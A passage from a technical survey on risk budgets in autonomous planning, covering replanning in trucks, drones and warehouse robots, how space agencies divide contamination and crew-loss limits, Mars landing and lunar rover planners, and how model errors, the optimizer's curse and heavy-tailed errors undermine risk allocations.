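In the first of two simulated experiments, a vehicle with a risk budget of 1% had to pass another vehicle turning left at a T-junction in a trailer yard. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each planner.

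| Planner | Collisions | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replanning with the same limit each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replanning with optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Replanning with a running balance | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The planner with a balance used its budget almost exactly and had a slightly lower cost than the planner that applied the same limit each time. Only the optimistic planner exceeded 1%, but the evidence for this is weak, because a planner with a true risk of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about one of every twelve sets of 1,000 runs.

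The experiment also didn't reproduce the factor of N. The planner that kept applying the same limit was the safest of the four. Huang and colleagues explain that the scenario contains only one risky event, so the planner could not use the same share of the risk budget twice.

In the second experiment, a tractor-trailer turned left behind one vehicle while another approached from the opposite direction. The approaching vehicle had a 70% chance of turning right and otherwise went straight. The risk budget was one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to about one collision per year of operation, similar to human drivers in trailer yards. The planner with a balance had a 9.6% lower cost than the planner that applied the same limit each time. The latter kept further away from the other vehicles. No planner had a collision, but 1,000 runs are far too few to test such a strict limit.

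They also ran the algorithm on a real heavy truck that planned 20 times a second. The real truck turned into an aisle while a simulated truck came towards it and either turned or went straight. In three trials of each case, the real truck stayed within its budget and, when the simulated truck turned, used the budget mainly at the turning point. The fixed amount was 10⁻⁵ and the allowance was 10⁻⁶ per step. If the planner added this allowance each time it replanned, the limit would reach 7% after an hour, so an allowance small enough for a short manoeuvre could be far too large for a working day.

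### Risk that leaves no trace

Some budgets are easy to track because a system can observe how much it has used. *BACC* (2026) manages computing services that are allowed to miss their performance target in a small fraction of cases. If a service is allowed to miss its target in 0.1% of the minutes in a 30-day month, it can miss it for 43 minutes, and after missing it for 30, it has 13 left. The method limits the risk it will tolerate based on what remains, and keeps a reserve for the next few minutes.

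The rover can't count its risk this way. If it survives a shortcut, it observes the same thing whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%. It calculates every risk it records from its model, so if the model is wrong, its figure for the remaining risk budget is wrong too.

A risk budget also doesn't renew itself. In *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the budget limits the error in a drone's estimate of its own position to 9 metres. The drone can reset the error at certain places and always keeps a backup path to one of them, much as Huang and colleagues' vehicle can always stop within its budget. With a limit of 5 metres, the simulated drone never reached its goal but stayed within the limit.

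Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, use "risk budget" for an allowance that renews. Their framework counts how many recent control steps fell short of a safety margin, and can switch to a more cautious controller when there are too many. Old steps drop out of the count, so the car can use the allowance again. In their hardest tests, with 5 metres of uncertainty about a pedestrian's position, 94% to 96% of 300 runs had no collision. This may be a good way to decide when to be careful, but it doesn't limit the probability of a collision over a whole drive.

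Surviving a risk raises the remaining budget only very slightly, as with the ramp earlier. A rover that has used half of a 1% budget and survived can take a risk of 0.503% on the rest of the drive instead of 0.5%. Huang and colleagues ignore this correction, which makes their method slightly more cautious than necessary.

A replanning algorithm can easily restore, by accident, the part of the risk budget that an agent has already used. *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026) plans for a drone that makes several tours from a ground vehicle where it recharges. The designer limits the probability that the drone runs out of energy on any tour. When the drone and vehicle replan, the algorithm computes a new limit by setting aside the risk of tours beyond its planning horizon, but it does not deduct the risk of tours the drone has already flown.

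Suppose the limit is 10% and there are three tours, each with a 3.45% risk. After the first tour, the formula would allow 10% for the remaining two together, and after the second it would allow 10% for the last one alone. If the planner used these limits in full, the total risk would be 17.6%. Fowler and colleagues state that replanning preserves the original bound, but the formula seems to limit only the risk of the remaining tours. In their tests with a 10% limit, failures stayed well below it. The drone failed in at most 0.4% of runs with replanning, partly because it could end a tour early when its energy ran low.

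### Moving risk between branches

The ledger also has to keep the shares of risk set aside for branches the agent didn't enter, because reusing them can push the total risk over budget. Suppose the rover is back at the single slope with its sensor on and a 1% budget. After a "firm" reading, it no longer needs the share for "loose". But if it used the whole budget after either reading, each branch would contribute a full percentage point, and the total risk would be 2%.

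*A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) treats the remaining risk tolerance as a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. The planner can raise the tolerance in one branch only if it lowers it elsewhere, so that the probability-weighted average stays the same. To raise the limit after "loose" from 1% to 2%, the planner has to lower the limit after "firm" to 0.78%, because 0.82 × 0.78% + 0.18 × 2% = 1%. These limits still permit the rover's best plan. The planner has to set them before the reading, because afterwards there is no other branch to take risk from.

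Huang and colleagues' algorithm never makes such transfers. The balance is 1% after either reading, so the rover would have to stop after "loose", as it does when the limit applies in every branch.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, account for risk without tracking a remaining budget. Each time the agent replans, it calculates how safe the old plan is from its current state, and the new plan must be at least as safe. The rover's old plan has a 1.05% risk after "loose" and a 0.74% risk after "firm", so these are the limits for any new plan. The total risk therefore stays at or below the original 0.794%.

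If the first plan was safer than required, the planner can give up some of the difference later. Each new plan then has to keep only a fraction γₖ of the old plan's probability of safety. If S₀ is the first plan's probability of safety, the probability for the whole mission is at least

S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_(N−1)

where N is now the number of steps in the mission. The planner can always meet the constraint by keeping the old plan. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

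The drawback is that the limit loosens after bad luck. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems that run indefinitely, with a separate limit on each constraint at each step. If the old plan would now certainly violate a constraint, the required probability of meeting it falls to zero, so the constraint no longer restricts the new action. The guarantee still holds on average, as it did for the branches the rover gave up earlier. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) also lets the planner relax constraints it can't meet, but only as little as necessary.

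### Adjusting the price of risk during operation

A planner can also do without a ledger and change the price of risk in response to what happens. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, simulate a robot that crosses a warehouse many times. It can drive through a zone where people work or take a longer route around it, and a run ends if the robot touches someone. The planner adds a price λ for risk to the cost of each route and updates it after every run:

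new λ = old λ + step size × (1 if there was a contact, otherwise 0, minus Δ)

With a 2% budget, and ignoring the gradual reduction in step size, a contact raises the penalty 49 times as much as a safe run lowers it. The penalty therefore stops drifting when about one run in fifty ends in a contact.

As Arief and colleagues lowered the budget from 30% to 2%, the average contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1%, compared with 30.7% without a limit. The average cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99 as the robot took the longer route more often. At intermediate budgets, the average met the limit, but individual simulation instances could exceed it because the penalty on risk kept moving above and below the right level.

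This movement also had an advantage at intermediate budgets. Over many runs, the robot alternated between the two routes, much as the rover did when it tossed a coin, so its expected cost was 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single policy within the limit.

In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) use a similar update within a single run. The planner becomes more cautious when the loss it just observed is above a target ε, and bolder when the loss is below ε. They prove that the average loss after t steps is at most ε + c/t, where c depends on the starting point, the step size and how quickly cautious behaviour takes effect. The proof assumes only that sufficiently cautious behaviour will keep losses low after a certain number of steps, so it needs no model of the world.

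This is a great advantage when predictions are unreliable, but the guarantee is weak for the early steps. With a target of 1% and *c* = 20, the limit on the average loss would be 21% after 100 steps and 3% after 1,000. When Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on recorded pedestrian movements, the simulated robot collided with people if the step size was too small for it to react in time. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies related feedback to the prediction errors of a robot moving through crowds, again with a guarantee about the long-run average.

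These methods work best when losses are survivable and frequent enough to learn from. On the rover's 100-leg drive, the penalty on risk would fall after each completed leg and rise only after a failure, when the rover would already be lost.

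## How space missions apportion risk

A failed spacecraft can rarely try again, so space agencies can't learn the right level of caution from a series of small losses. They have to decide before launch how much probability of failure each part of a mission may carry. Managers divide an overall limit among missions, flight phases or subsystems and write the shares into requirements. Engineers also use software to divide a limit among the manoeuvres of a landing, a drive or a transfer between orbits.

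### A limit on contaminating Mars

Planetary protection means preventing spacecraft from carrying living organisms between worlds. Microbes from Earth that grew on Mars could ruin the search for native life. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, therefore set a maximum permitted probability of contamination. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, in *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars* (1965), worked out how clean each lander had to be for scientists to have a good chance of finishing their exploration of Mars before any lander contaminated it.

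Later reports by the US National Research Council write the Sagan–Coleman formula as

P_c = N × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_G

N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before cleaning and sterilisation, and R is the fraction left afterwards. The other factors are the probabilities that a microbe survives the flight (P_S), that the spacecraft hits the planet (P_I), that the microbe gets out of the spacecraft (P_R) and that it then grows (P_G). Strictly, the product is the expected number of microbes that grow, which is never smaller than the probability that at least one grows.

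For example, suppose a lander starts with 100,000 microbes and heating kills all but one in 10,000, leaving ten. If one in ten of those survives the flight, one in a hundred of the survivors gets out of the lander, and one in a hundred of those grows, the probability of contamination is at most 0.01%.

COSPAR set the overall limit at 0.1% for the whole period of exploration. It gave 0.044% each to the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.012% to all other countries together. A country with a share of 0.044% that planned four landings could allow each of them 0.011%, a limit the lander in the example would just meet. This method uses Boole's inequality in the same way as dividing risk over time steps, and it has the same weakness. If one country flew fewer missions than expected, its unused share did not raise the limits for the others.

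The least certain factor was the probability of growth. NASA used one in a million for the Viking landers of 1976. After Viking found a dry and chemically hostile surface, a National Research Council committee estimated it at below one in ten billion for the top 6 cm of soil outside the polar regions. Under the same contamination limit, a lander on that soil could carry 10,000 times as many microbes.

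In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced these calculations with mission categories, each with its own cleaning rules. A Mars lander that does not look for life may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. Engineers can check the spore count by taking swabs, but they can't check the probability of growth that way.

### The objection to multiplying unknown factors

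The probability limit still applies to the icy moons. COSPAR requires that a mission to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, have less than a 0.01% chance of contaminating that ocean. Engineers calculated this chance by multiplying microbe counts and probabilities. *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies*, a 2012 National Research Council report, recommended against this method unless scientific data firmly established each factor's value, its statistical variation and its independence from the other factors.

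Both parts of the objection matter. If six factors are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of a million. Treating dependent factors as independent can also make the product too low. Suppose 1% of the microbes on a spacecraft are hardy enough to survive both heating and radiation, and the rest survive neither. Multiplying the two survival rates gives 0.01%, but 1% of the microbes survive.

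The committee proposed yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the moon has liquid water and whether it has the chemical elements that life needs. If any answer shows that microbes from Earth could not grow there, the spacecraft needs only routine cleaning. One question is still about a probability, namely whether the spacecraft has less than a 0.01% chance of reaching a habitable place within 1,000 years. Engineers can calculate probabilities for the paths of spacecraft but not for the growth of microbes, so the committee accepted only the former.

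COSPAR kept its limit for Europa, and the engineers of NASA's Europa Clipper spacecraft worked to it. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (McCoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that represents uncertain inputs as probability distributions instead of single values. Using distributions addresses the complaint about false precision better than the complaint about ignorance, since somebody still has to choose them. Yes-or-no questions also require that kind of judgement. An expert who thinks a moon is 95% likely to be sterile has to answer yes or no, and the answer doesn't record the remaining 5%.

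NASA's 2021 procedural requirements and 2022 technical standard mix the two approaches, keeping spore counts for Mars landers and probability limits for events that depend on orbits. For example, a rocket's upper stage may have at most a 0.01% chance of hitting Mars within 50 years of launch.

### Dividing the risk to a crew

NASA also limits the probability of losing a crew, and divides that limit among the phases of a flight. The 2014 annual report of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gives the limits for a flight of the Orion capsule to the vicinity of the Moon.

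| Phase | Permitted probability of losing the crew |
| --- | --- |
| Launch and ascent | 1 in 300 |
| Flight near the Moon | 1 in 150 |
| Return and landing | 1 in 300 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 75 |

The three shares add up exactly to the total. This sum slightly overstates the risk because a crew can be lost only once. If a mission used all three shares in full, the true probability of losing the crew would be 1 in 75.3, so almost none of the risk budget would go unused.

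Dividing the limit this way lets separate teams work in parallel. The engineers responsible for the rocket can design to 1 in 300 without knowing how the capsule's heat shield will perform. But the teams can't easily trade risk with each other. If the ascent turned out to be much safer than required, the heat shield would still have to meet its own limit unless managers rewrote the requirements.

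No agency can confirm such numbers by counting losses, because that would take hundreds of flights. Engineers calculate them from models of how components fail, so a share of 1 in 300 is mainly a design requirement.

The thresholds of 91% and 96% for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, mentioned earlier, instead governed a decision during flight. Sending twin spacecraft also gives some protection against total failure. If both had been at their thresholds and their failures had been independent, NASA would have had an 87% chance of landing both and only a 0.36% chance of losing both. A flaw in their shared design would have raised the chance of losing both, just as loose ground did for two rovers crossing side by side.

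### One price of risk for a whole landing

The chance-constrained dynamic programming of Ono and colleagues, mentioned earlier, adjusts a single price of risk until the plan fits its budget. It starts with an indicator for each step k of the task:

I_k = 1 if the spacecraft is outside its permitted region at step k, and 0 otherwise

The expected value of I_k is the probability of failing at that step. By Boole's inequality, the plan meets its risk budget Δ if the expected sum of the indicators is at most Δ. This sum has the same form as the cost, which is also a total over steps, so the planner can combine the two using a price of risk λ:

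cost of step k = ordinary cost + λ × I_k

For any given price, dynamic programming finds the best policy, and a second pass adds up its risk. The planner searches for the right price as follows:

1. Find the best policy at a price of zero. If it meets the budget, stop.
2. Find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If even this exceeds the budget, report that the task is impossible.
3. Otherwise, start with a low price whose policy exceeds the budget and a high price whose policy meets it.
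4. Try a price between them, chosen by Brent's method, and replace the low or the high price depending on the resulting risk.
5. Stop when the possible error in the solution is small enough, and use the policy for the high price.

The penalty on risk determines how the budget is divided among the steps, so nobody has to set each step's share. Using the high penalty at the end ensures that the policy meets the budget.

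Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-stage Mars landing. The lander can move its expected landing point by up to 3,000 metres during entry, 20 metres during the powered descent and 6 metres in a last manoeuvre to avoid hazards. Each correction has a random error. The map covers 2 km by 2 km of real Martian terrain at a resolution of 1 metre, so there are four million possible states at each time step. The aim is to minimise the distance the rover must then drive to visit scientific targets.

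| Risk budget | Price of a certain failure | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

With a risk budget of 0.1%, the planner uses less than a sixth of it. As the penalty on risk rises past about 800 metres, the best scientific target changes to one with fewer obstacles around it, and the risk drops suddenly. No penalty gives a risk in between, just as none made the rover cross slowly when a slow crossing was worth only 1.

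In the table, raising the budget from 0.01% to 1% makes the loss of the lander about a hundred times as likely but shortens the drive by less than 8 metres. The planner still chooses the shorter drive because it assigns no value to reducing risk below the budget. A project manager who saw all three rows would almost certainly choose the last.

Over 40 runs with random targets and a 0.1% risk budget, the method needed 16 values of the risk penalty and about three minutes on average. In a separate path-planning test, Ono and colleagues simulated each policy 10,000 times. With a 10% budget, the calculated risk was 8.70% and the policy failed in 8.05% of simulations. With a 1% budget, the calculated risk was 0.95% and the policy failed in 0.81% of simulations. The small difference between calculated and simulated risk comes from Boole's inequality.

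All of this assumes that the spacecraft observes its state exactly. At each stage, the planner has the point where the lander would come down without further corrections and a map of where it must not land. The only uncertainty is about future errors. If the lander's position were also uncertain, the planner would have to use probability distributions over positions, and a table with one entry for each of four million positions would no longer be enough.

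### Landing accuracy against driving distance

Landing closer to the target shortens the rover's drive, but the equipment for landing accurately uses mass and money that could have gone into a better rover. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram (2012) calculated this trade-off for a rover that NASA was considering for launch in 2018. They modelled two technologies. A powered divert moves the lander by up to 300 metres, with an error of up to 100 metres. Hazard avoidance moves it by up to 2 metres just before touchdown, with an error of up to 1 metre. The rover had to visit seven of twelve targets, and the mission could have at most a 1% chance of failure.

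| Technology on board | Expected drive |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 10,443 m |
| Hazard avoidance only | 9,145 m |
| Both | 8,657 m |
| Powered divert only | No landing site meets the limit |

Together, the two technologies shorten the drive by 17%, and hazard avoidance alone accounts for most of that. Hazard avoidance also makes the powered divert usable, although it moves the lander by only 2 metres.

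The last row depends on how Kuwata and colleagues treat errors. They had a probability distribution for the wind during the parachute descent but none for the errors of the two new technologies, so for those they assumed the worst case within fixed limits. If a single dangerous rock lies within 100 metres of the divert's target, the planner counts a landing there as a certain failure. If such rocks covered 0.5% of that circle and the lander were equally likely to come down anywhere in it, the true risk would be 0.5%, which is within the limit. Hazard avoidance removes the problem because the lander can steer around small rocks just before touchdown.

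In effect, this gives the whole 1% to the descent under the parachute and nothing to the later stages. The allocation reflects what the engineers knew rather than where taking risk would be most useful. This is sensible for a stage with no reliable statistics, but it can make a new technology look worse than it is. The study also leaves out rover breakdowns, so the drive gets no share of the risk budget either.

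### A solar rover in lunar shadow

*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) simulates a solar-powered rover exploring craters near the Moon's south pole, where some ground is always dark. The main danger is breakdowns, which happen once every 5 km on average and stop the rover for ten hours each time. A stop in sunlight does little harm, but a stop in the dark uses 800 of the battery's 7,000 watt-hours and may cause the rover to miss its next chance to recharge.

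If faults occur at a constant rate α per metre, the probability of at least one fault over a distance d is

1 − e^(−αd)

which is 4.7% for one 240-metre square of the map. A planner that allowed for every possible sequence of faults would face a huge tree of plans. Lamarre and colleagues shorten it by working out a recovery policy in advance. For every place, time and battery level, this policy gives the action most likely to get the rover to safety, and the probability that it will fail. The planner then searches only for a route without faults. At each point where a fault could occur, it ends the branch and uses the risk of the recovery policy from there.

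Without a risk limit, the planned drive to five scientific sites took 53.4 hours, and the rover's chance of being lost peaked at 23% near the first site. With a 2% limit, the planner found a route that was about half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours, an increase of less than 5%. The risk on this route never rose above 1.7%.

They then simulated 10,000 drives with random faults and compared the results with the dynamic programming of Ono and colleagues.

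| Planner | Average number of sites reached | Rovers lost | Time to first plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic programming with a price of risk | 2.79 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
| Routes with a recovery policy | 2.77 | 1.5% | 31 minutes |

Both planners stayed within 2%. The faster one lost nearly twice as many rovers and reached slightly fewer sites, so its advantage is speed. Dynamic programming is slow here partly because it keeps a separate entry for every number of sites visited, which makes its table six times as large. It must also solve the whole problem again for each penalty on risk.

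After a fault, the faster planner looks for a new route with the same 2% limit, so the total risk could exceed 2%, as in the earlier examples of replanning. This did not happen in the tests, where the rate was 1.5%, but the method does not rule it out.

Where and when faults occur can matter more than how many occur. In a longer simulated expedition with a 5% risk limit, two rovers each had six faults and visited both of their sites, but one reached safety and the other was lost.

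### Spacecraft trajectories with fixed shares

The main risks in travel between planets are a collision, a missed target and a shortage of propellant. Designers have usually handled these risks with margins based on experience. *Robust Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization under Uncertainties via Sequential Covariance Steering* (Kumagai and Oguri, 2025) describes the usual process, in which one group designs a trajectory, another analyses its uncertainty and recommends margins, and the two repeat these steps until the margins are large enough. Near the Moon, a spacecraft may make frequent close passes that each need their own margins, so the process becomes slow and may leave no workable trajectory.

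The alternative is to optimise the planned path and the rule for correcting it together, under chance constraints. The usual objective is the amount of manoeuvring that will be enough in 99% of cases. Oguri and Lantoine (2026), in *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty*, apply this to a flight to the dwarf planet Ceres that swings past Mars on the way. They limit the probability of coming too close to Mars, and the probability that a correction will demand more thrust than the engine can give. The thrust constraint is

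planned thrust + m × spread of the corrections ≤ maximum thrust

where m depends on the permitted risk.

Both papers set the risk for each constraint in advance, and the limit on thrust is the same at every step. *Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control for Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit spacecraft rendezvous* (2025) also sets risk in advance, applying one chosen probability at all times to keep an approaching spacecraft inside its corridor. The software moves the path and narrows the spread of errors, but it does not move risk from one constraint to another. The work of Pilipovsky and Tsiotras described earlier is an exception because it also adjusts each constraint's share of the risk.

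The numbers in Oguri and Lantoine help explain why designers accept fixed shares. For thrust in three dimensions, m is 3.37 at a risk of 1% and 4.03 at 0.1%. If the maximum thrust is 100 and the spread is 5, the planned thrust can be at most 100 − 5m, which is about 83.2 at 1% risk and 79.8 at 0.1%. Accepting ten times the risk therefore raises the limit by only 3.3 units. An older formula gives an m of 5.45 at 0.1%, which limits the planned thrust to 72.8. Replacing that formula raises the limit by 7.1 units without adding risk.

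Fixed shares still have a drawback, because they no longer add up to a limit that anyone has chosen. With 50 thrust periods at 0.1% each, Boole's inequality guarantees only that the risk of at least one violation is at most 5%. This may not matter for thrust, since an engine that can't deliver a full correction now may be able to make it up later, but it matters a great deal for collisions.

The margins also depend on the errors being Gaussian, but gravity distorts their distribution over a long flight. Wolf and McMahon (2026), in *Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints for Robust Planning in Nonlinear Systems*, bound the true risk when the real distribution is within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the Gaussian. By their bound, a calculated risk of 1% could really be as high as 2.7% if the divergence is only 0.01 nats. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization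 via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption by testing constraints on sampled flights. The method first computes a path ignoring uncertainty, then trains a controller only to make that path robust.

### Losing control near another spacecraft

Designers of a spacecraft that will approach a space station also plan for the loss of its thrusters. They usually require passive safety, which means that if the spacecraft loses control at any moment, it will drift for a specified time without hitting the station.

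*Towards Robust Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformers* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2024) treats the loss of control at each moment as a separate contingency. If control is lost at moment i, the drifting spacecraft must stay out of a forbidden zone with probability at least 1 − Δᵢ, where the designer chooses each Δᵢ. A transformer, a type of neural network, generates a first trajectory, which an ordinary optimiser then improves while enforcing the constraints. This lowered the value the optimiser minimises by up to 30% and halved the number of cases without a solution. *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint, with a large forbidden zone at first and a smaller one when the spacecraft is close to its target.

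These limits apply given that the failure has happened. Nothing in the constraint depends on how likely the failure is. If qᵢ is the probability of losing control at moment i, and this can happen only once, the total probability of a collision from this cause is at most

q₁Δ₁ + q₂Δ₂ + … + qₙΔₙ

This is the same weighted sum that applied to branches. If the chance of losing control at some point is 2%, and the chance of collision after a failure at any given moment is limited to 1%, the total risk is at most 0.02%. A planner with a risk budget of 0.1% for the whole approach could save propellant by allowing a 5% chance of collision after a failure, and much more at moments when a failure was very unlikely. Separate limits for each moment rule this out, and they don't require an estimate of how often thrusters fail.

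Other designs use no probabilities for this contingency. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) requires the spacecraft to stay clear after an incomplete burn and throughout the drift that follows. It leaves out random errors in navigation and thrust, on the grounds that incomplete burns matter more. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) follows NASA's practice of dividing the approach in two. Far from the station, the spacecraft must be safe even if it loses all its thrusters. Close in, there may be no such path, so it must be able to steer away with the thrusters that remain after a specified level of failure. This rule changes which failures the plan must survive as the spacecraft gets closer, whereas a risk budget would change the probability allowed for each failure.

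### Reserves and spending

Managers who divide a risk limit on paper often hold some of it in reserve, which an optimiser does not do unless instructed. For example, suppose the rover has to drive down its ramp, at a risk of 0.2%, and then cross the slope with its sensor on. Under the optimiser's plan, the rover crosses fast after a "firm" reading and slowly after a "loose" one, for a value of 9.28 and a total risk of 0.992%. If managers instead allocate 0.2% to the ramp and 0.5% to the slope, and hold 0.3% in reserve, the rover must cross slowly after either reading, which reduces the value to 6 and the total risk to 0.49%.

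If the ramp turns out to be twice as dangerous as expected, the optimiser's plan has a risk of 1.19%, which exceeds the limit, while the managers' plan stays within it at 0.69%. The managers give up 3.28 in value to hold the reserve, whether or not the risk estimate is wrong.

Managers can recover most of that loss by releasing the reserve at the right time. If pictures taken after landing show that the ramp is as safe as expected, managers can raise the slope's risk limit to 0.8%, which is enough for the best plan. If the pictures show a risk of 0.4%, managers keep the limit at 0.5% and the rover goes slowly. An optimiser that replanned using the same pictures would make the same choices, so the reserve adds nothing to replanning for dangers that the model includes and the agent can observe in time.

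A reserve is useful because it covers dangers that the model leaves out. Kuwata and colleagues gave their planner the full 1% risk budget although it ignored rover breakdowns, and Lamarre and colleagues assumed that all faults occur at one known rate and last equally long. In either case, a designer who wanted the limit to cover the whole mission would have to give the optimiser a smaller budget and keep the rest for other risks.

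## What happens to the allocation when the model is wrong

A planner calculates every share of risk from its model, so a plan that fits the budget in the calculation may exceed it on the real slope. This can happen if loose ground is more common or the sensor is less accurate than in the model, if large steering errors are more frequent than a bell curve would give, or if the slope has a danger that the model leaves out.

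### How much error the rover's plans can stand

The rover's best plan is to go fast after "firm" and slowly after "loose", at a calculated risk of 0.794%. If p is the true probability of loose ground, the plan's true risk is

(1 − p) × 0.46% + p × 3.8%

where the two percentages are its risks on firm and on loose ground. The total reaches the 1% budget when p is 16%, so the planner can underestimate loose ground by more than a third before the plan breaks its limit. The table gives the tolerance of four plans. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption and leaves the other at its original value, 10% for loose ground or 90% for the sensor.

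| Plan | Expected value | Calculated risk | Within budget while loose ground is at most | Within budget while the sensor is right at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast after "firm", coin toss after "loose" | 9.37 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Fast after "firm", slow after "loose" | 9.28 | 0.794% | 16% | 76% |
| Fast after "firm", stop after "loose" | 8.2 | 0.605% | 35% | 65% |
| Always slow | 6 | 0.29% | 47% | any accuracy |

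The coin adds 0.09 to the expected value but removes all tolerance for error in the model. If the true probability of loose ground is 20%, the plan with the coin has a risk of 1.54%, compared with 1.13% without the coin and 0.76% for the plan that stops.

Two errors in the model can together push the plan's risk over the limit even when neither would alone. The best plan has a risk of 0.89% if the chance of loose ground is 13%, and the same risk if the sensor is right 83% of the time. If both are true, the risk is 1.03%.

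The effect of a sensor error also depends on the type of slope. If the sensor is right on only half of all firm slopes, the rover goes slowly more often than it needs to, so it loses value but its risk falls to 0.65%. If the sensor is right on only half of all loose slopes, the risk rises to 1.51%. A designer with limited time for testing should therefore test the sensor on loose slopes first.

Further readings correct a wrong prior but not a wrong sensor model. If the true prior is 20% and the planner assumed 10%, then after one "firm" reading it puts the chance of loose ground at 1.2% when it should be 2.7%. After two "firm" readings, it estimates 0.14% when it should be 0.31%, a difference too small to matter. But suppose a hard crust makes one loose slope in ten look firm every time. A planner that treats readings as independent predicts two false "firm" readings in a row on 1% of loose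 slopes, when the true figure is 10%.

### Why optimisation favours errors that understate risk

A planner compares many plans and picks the one that looks best, and a plan can look best because the planner has underestimated its risk. If the planner's errors were unrelated to its choices, it would underestimate the risk of the chosen plan in some cases and overestimate it in others.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that in decision analysis the chosen option should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. If the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler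 (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some other simulated figures, but the shortfall still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

The same thing happens when a planner divides a risk budget. Suppose the rover has to cross three firm slopes, and a fast crossing has a true risk of 0.5% on each. The planner's estimates are 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, which are right on average. It plans to cross the first two slopes fast and the third slowly, at an estimated risk of 0.3% + 0.5% + 0.1%, or 0.9%. The true risk is 1.1%, which exceeds the 1% budget. With equal shares of a third of a percent, the planner would cross only the first slope fast, and the true risk would be 0.7%. It would still select the slope whose danger it had underestimated, but equal shares limit how much risk it can move to such a step.

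The more options a planner compares, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to fit the risk budget when it doesn't. If ten routes each have a true risk of 1.2%, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, there is an 82% chance that at least one route appears to fit a 1% budget.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst moves each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. If the planner moved its three estimates three quarters of the way towards their average, they would be 0.45%, 0.5% and 0.55%, and a second fast crossing would no longer fit. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post on the idea's history, notes that a separate paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.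 The remedy works for estimation errors that scatter around the truth, but it does not correct an assumption that makes every estimate too low.

### When large errors are more common than expected

A Gaussian error distribution is such an assumption. Planners can often estimate the standard deviation of a vehicle's position fairly well from ordinary errors, but the risk depends on rare, large errors. Suppose the rover's sideways errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails. The table compares the risk the planner calculates with the true risk.

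| Margin, in standard deviations | Risk if Gaussian | Risk if Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.64 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.63% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.26% |

The error makes no difference at a share of 5%, but at 0.01% the true risk is 26 times the share. Strict budgets and long tasks are the most exposed to this error because both lead to small shares.

In the earlier example of a rover passing a drop at two places, equal shares gave a margin of 25.8 cm at the first place, while the best route at the second stayed 40 cm away. Moving the unused risk from the second place to the first cut the first margin to 23.3 cm. Under the Laplace distribution, the total true risk is 1.48% with equal shares and 2.03% with optimised ones. Both plans exceed the 1% budget, but the plan with equal shares exceeds it by less because it left almost half of the budget unused.

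However, equal shares are not always safer. If a planner divides 1% equally among ten steps and uses every share fully, the true risks add up to 6.3%. If it puts the whole 1% on one step and takes almost no risk elsewhere, the total is much closer to 1.9%. The unused part of the budget, rather than the equality of the shares, protected the rover beside the drop.

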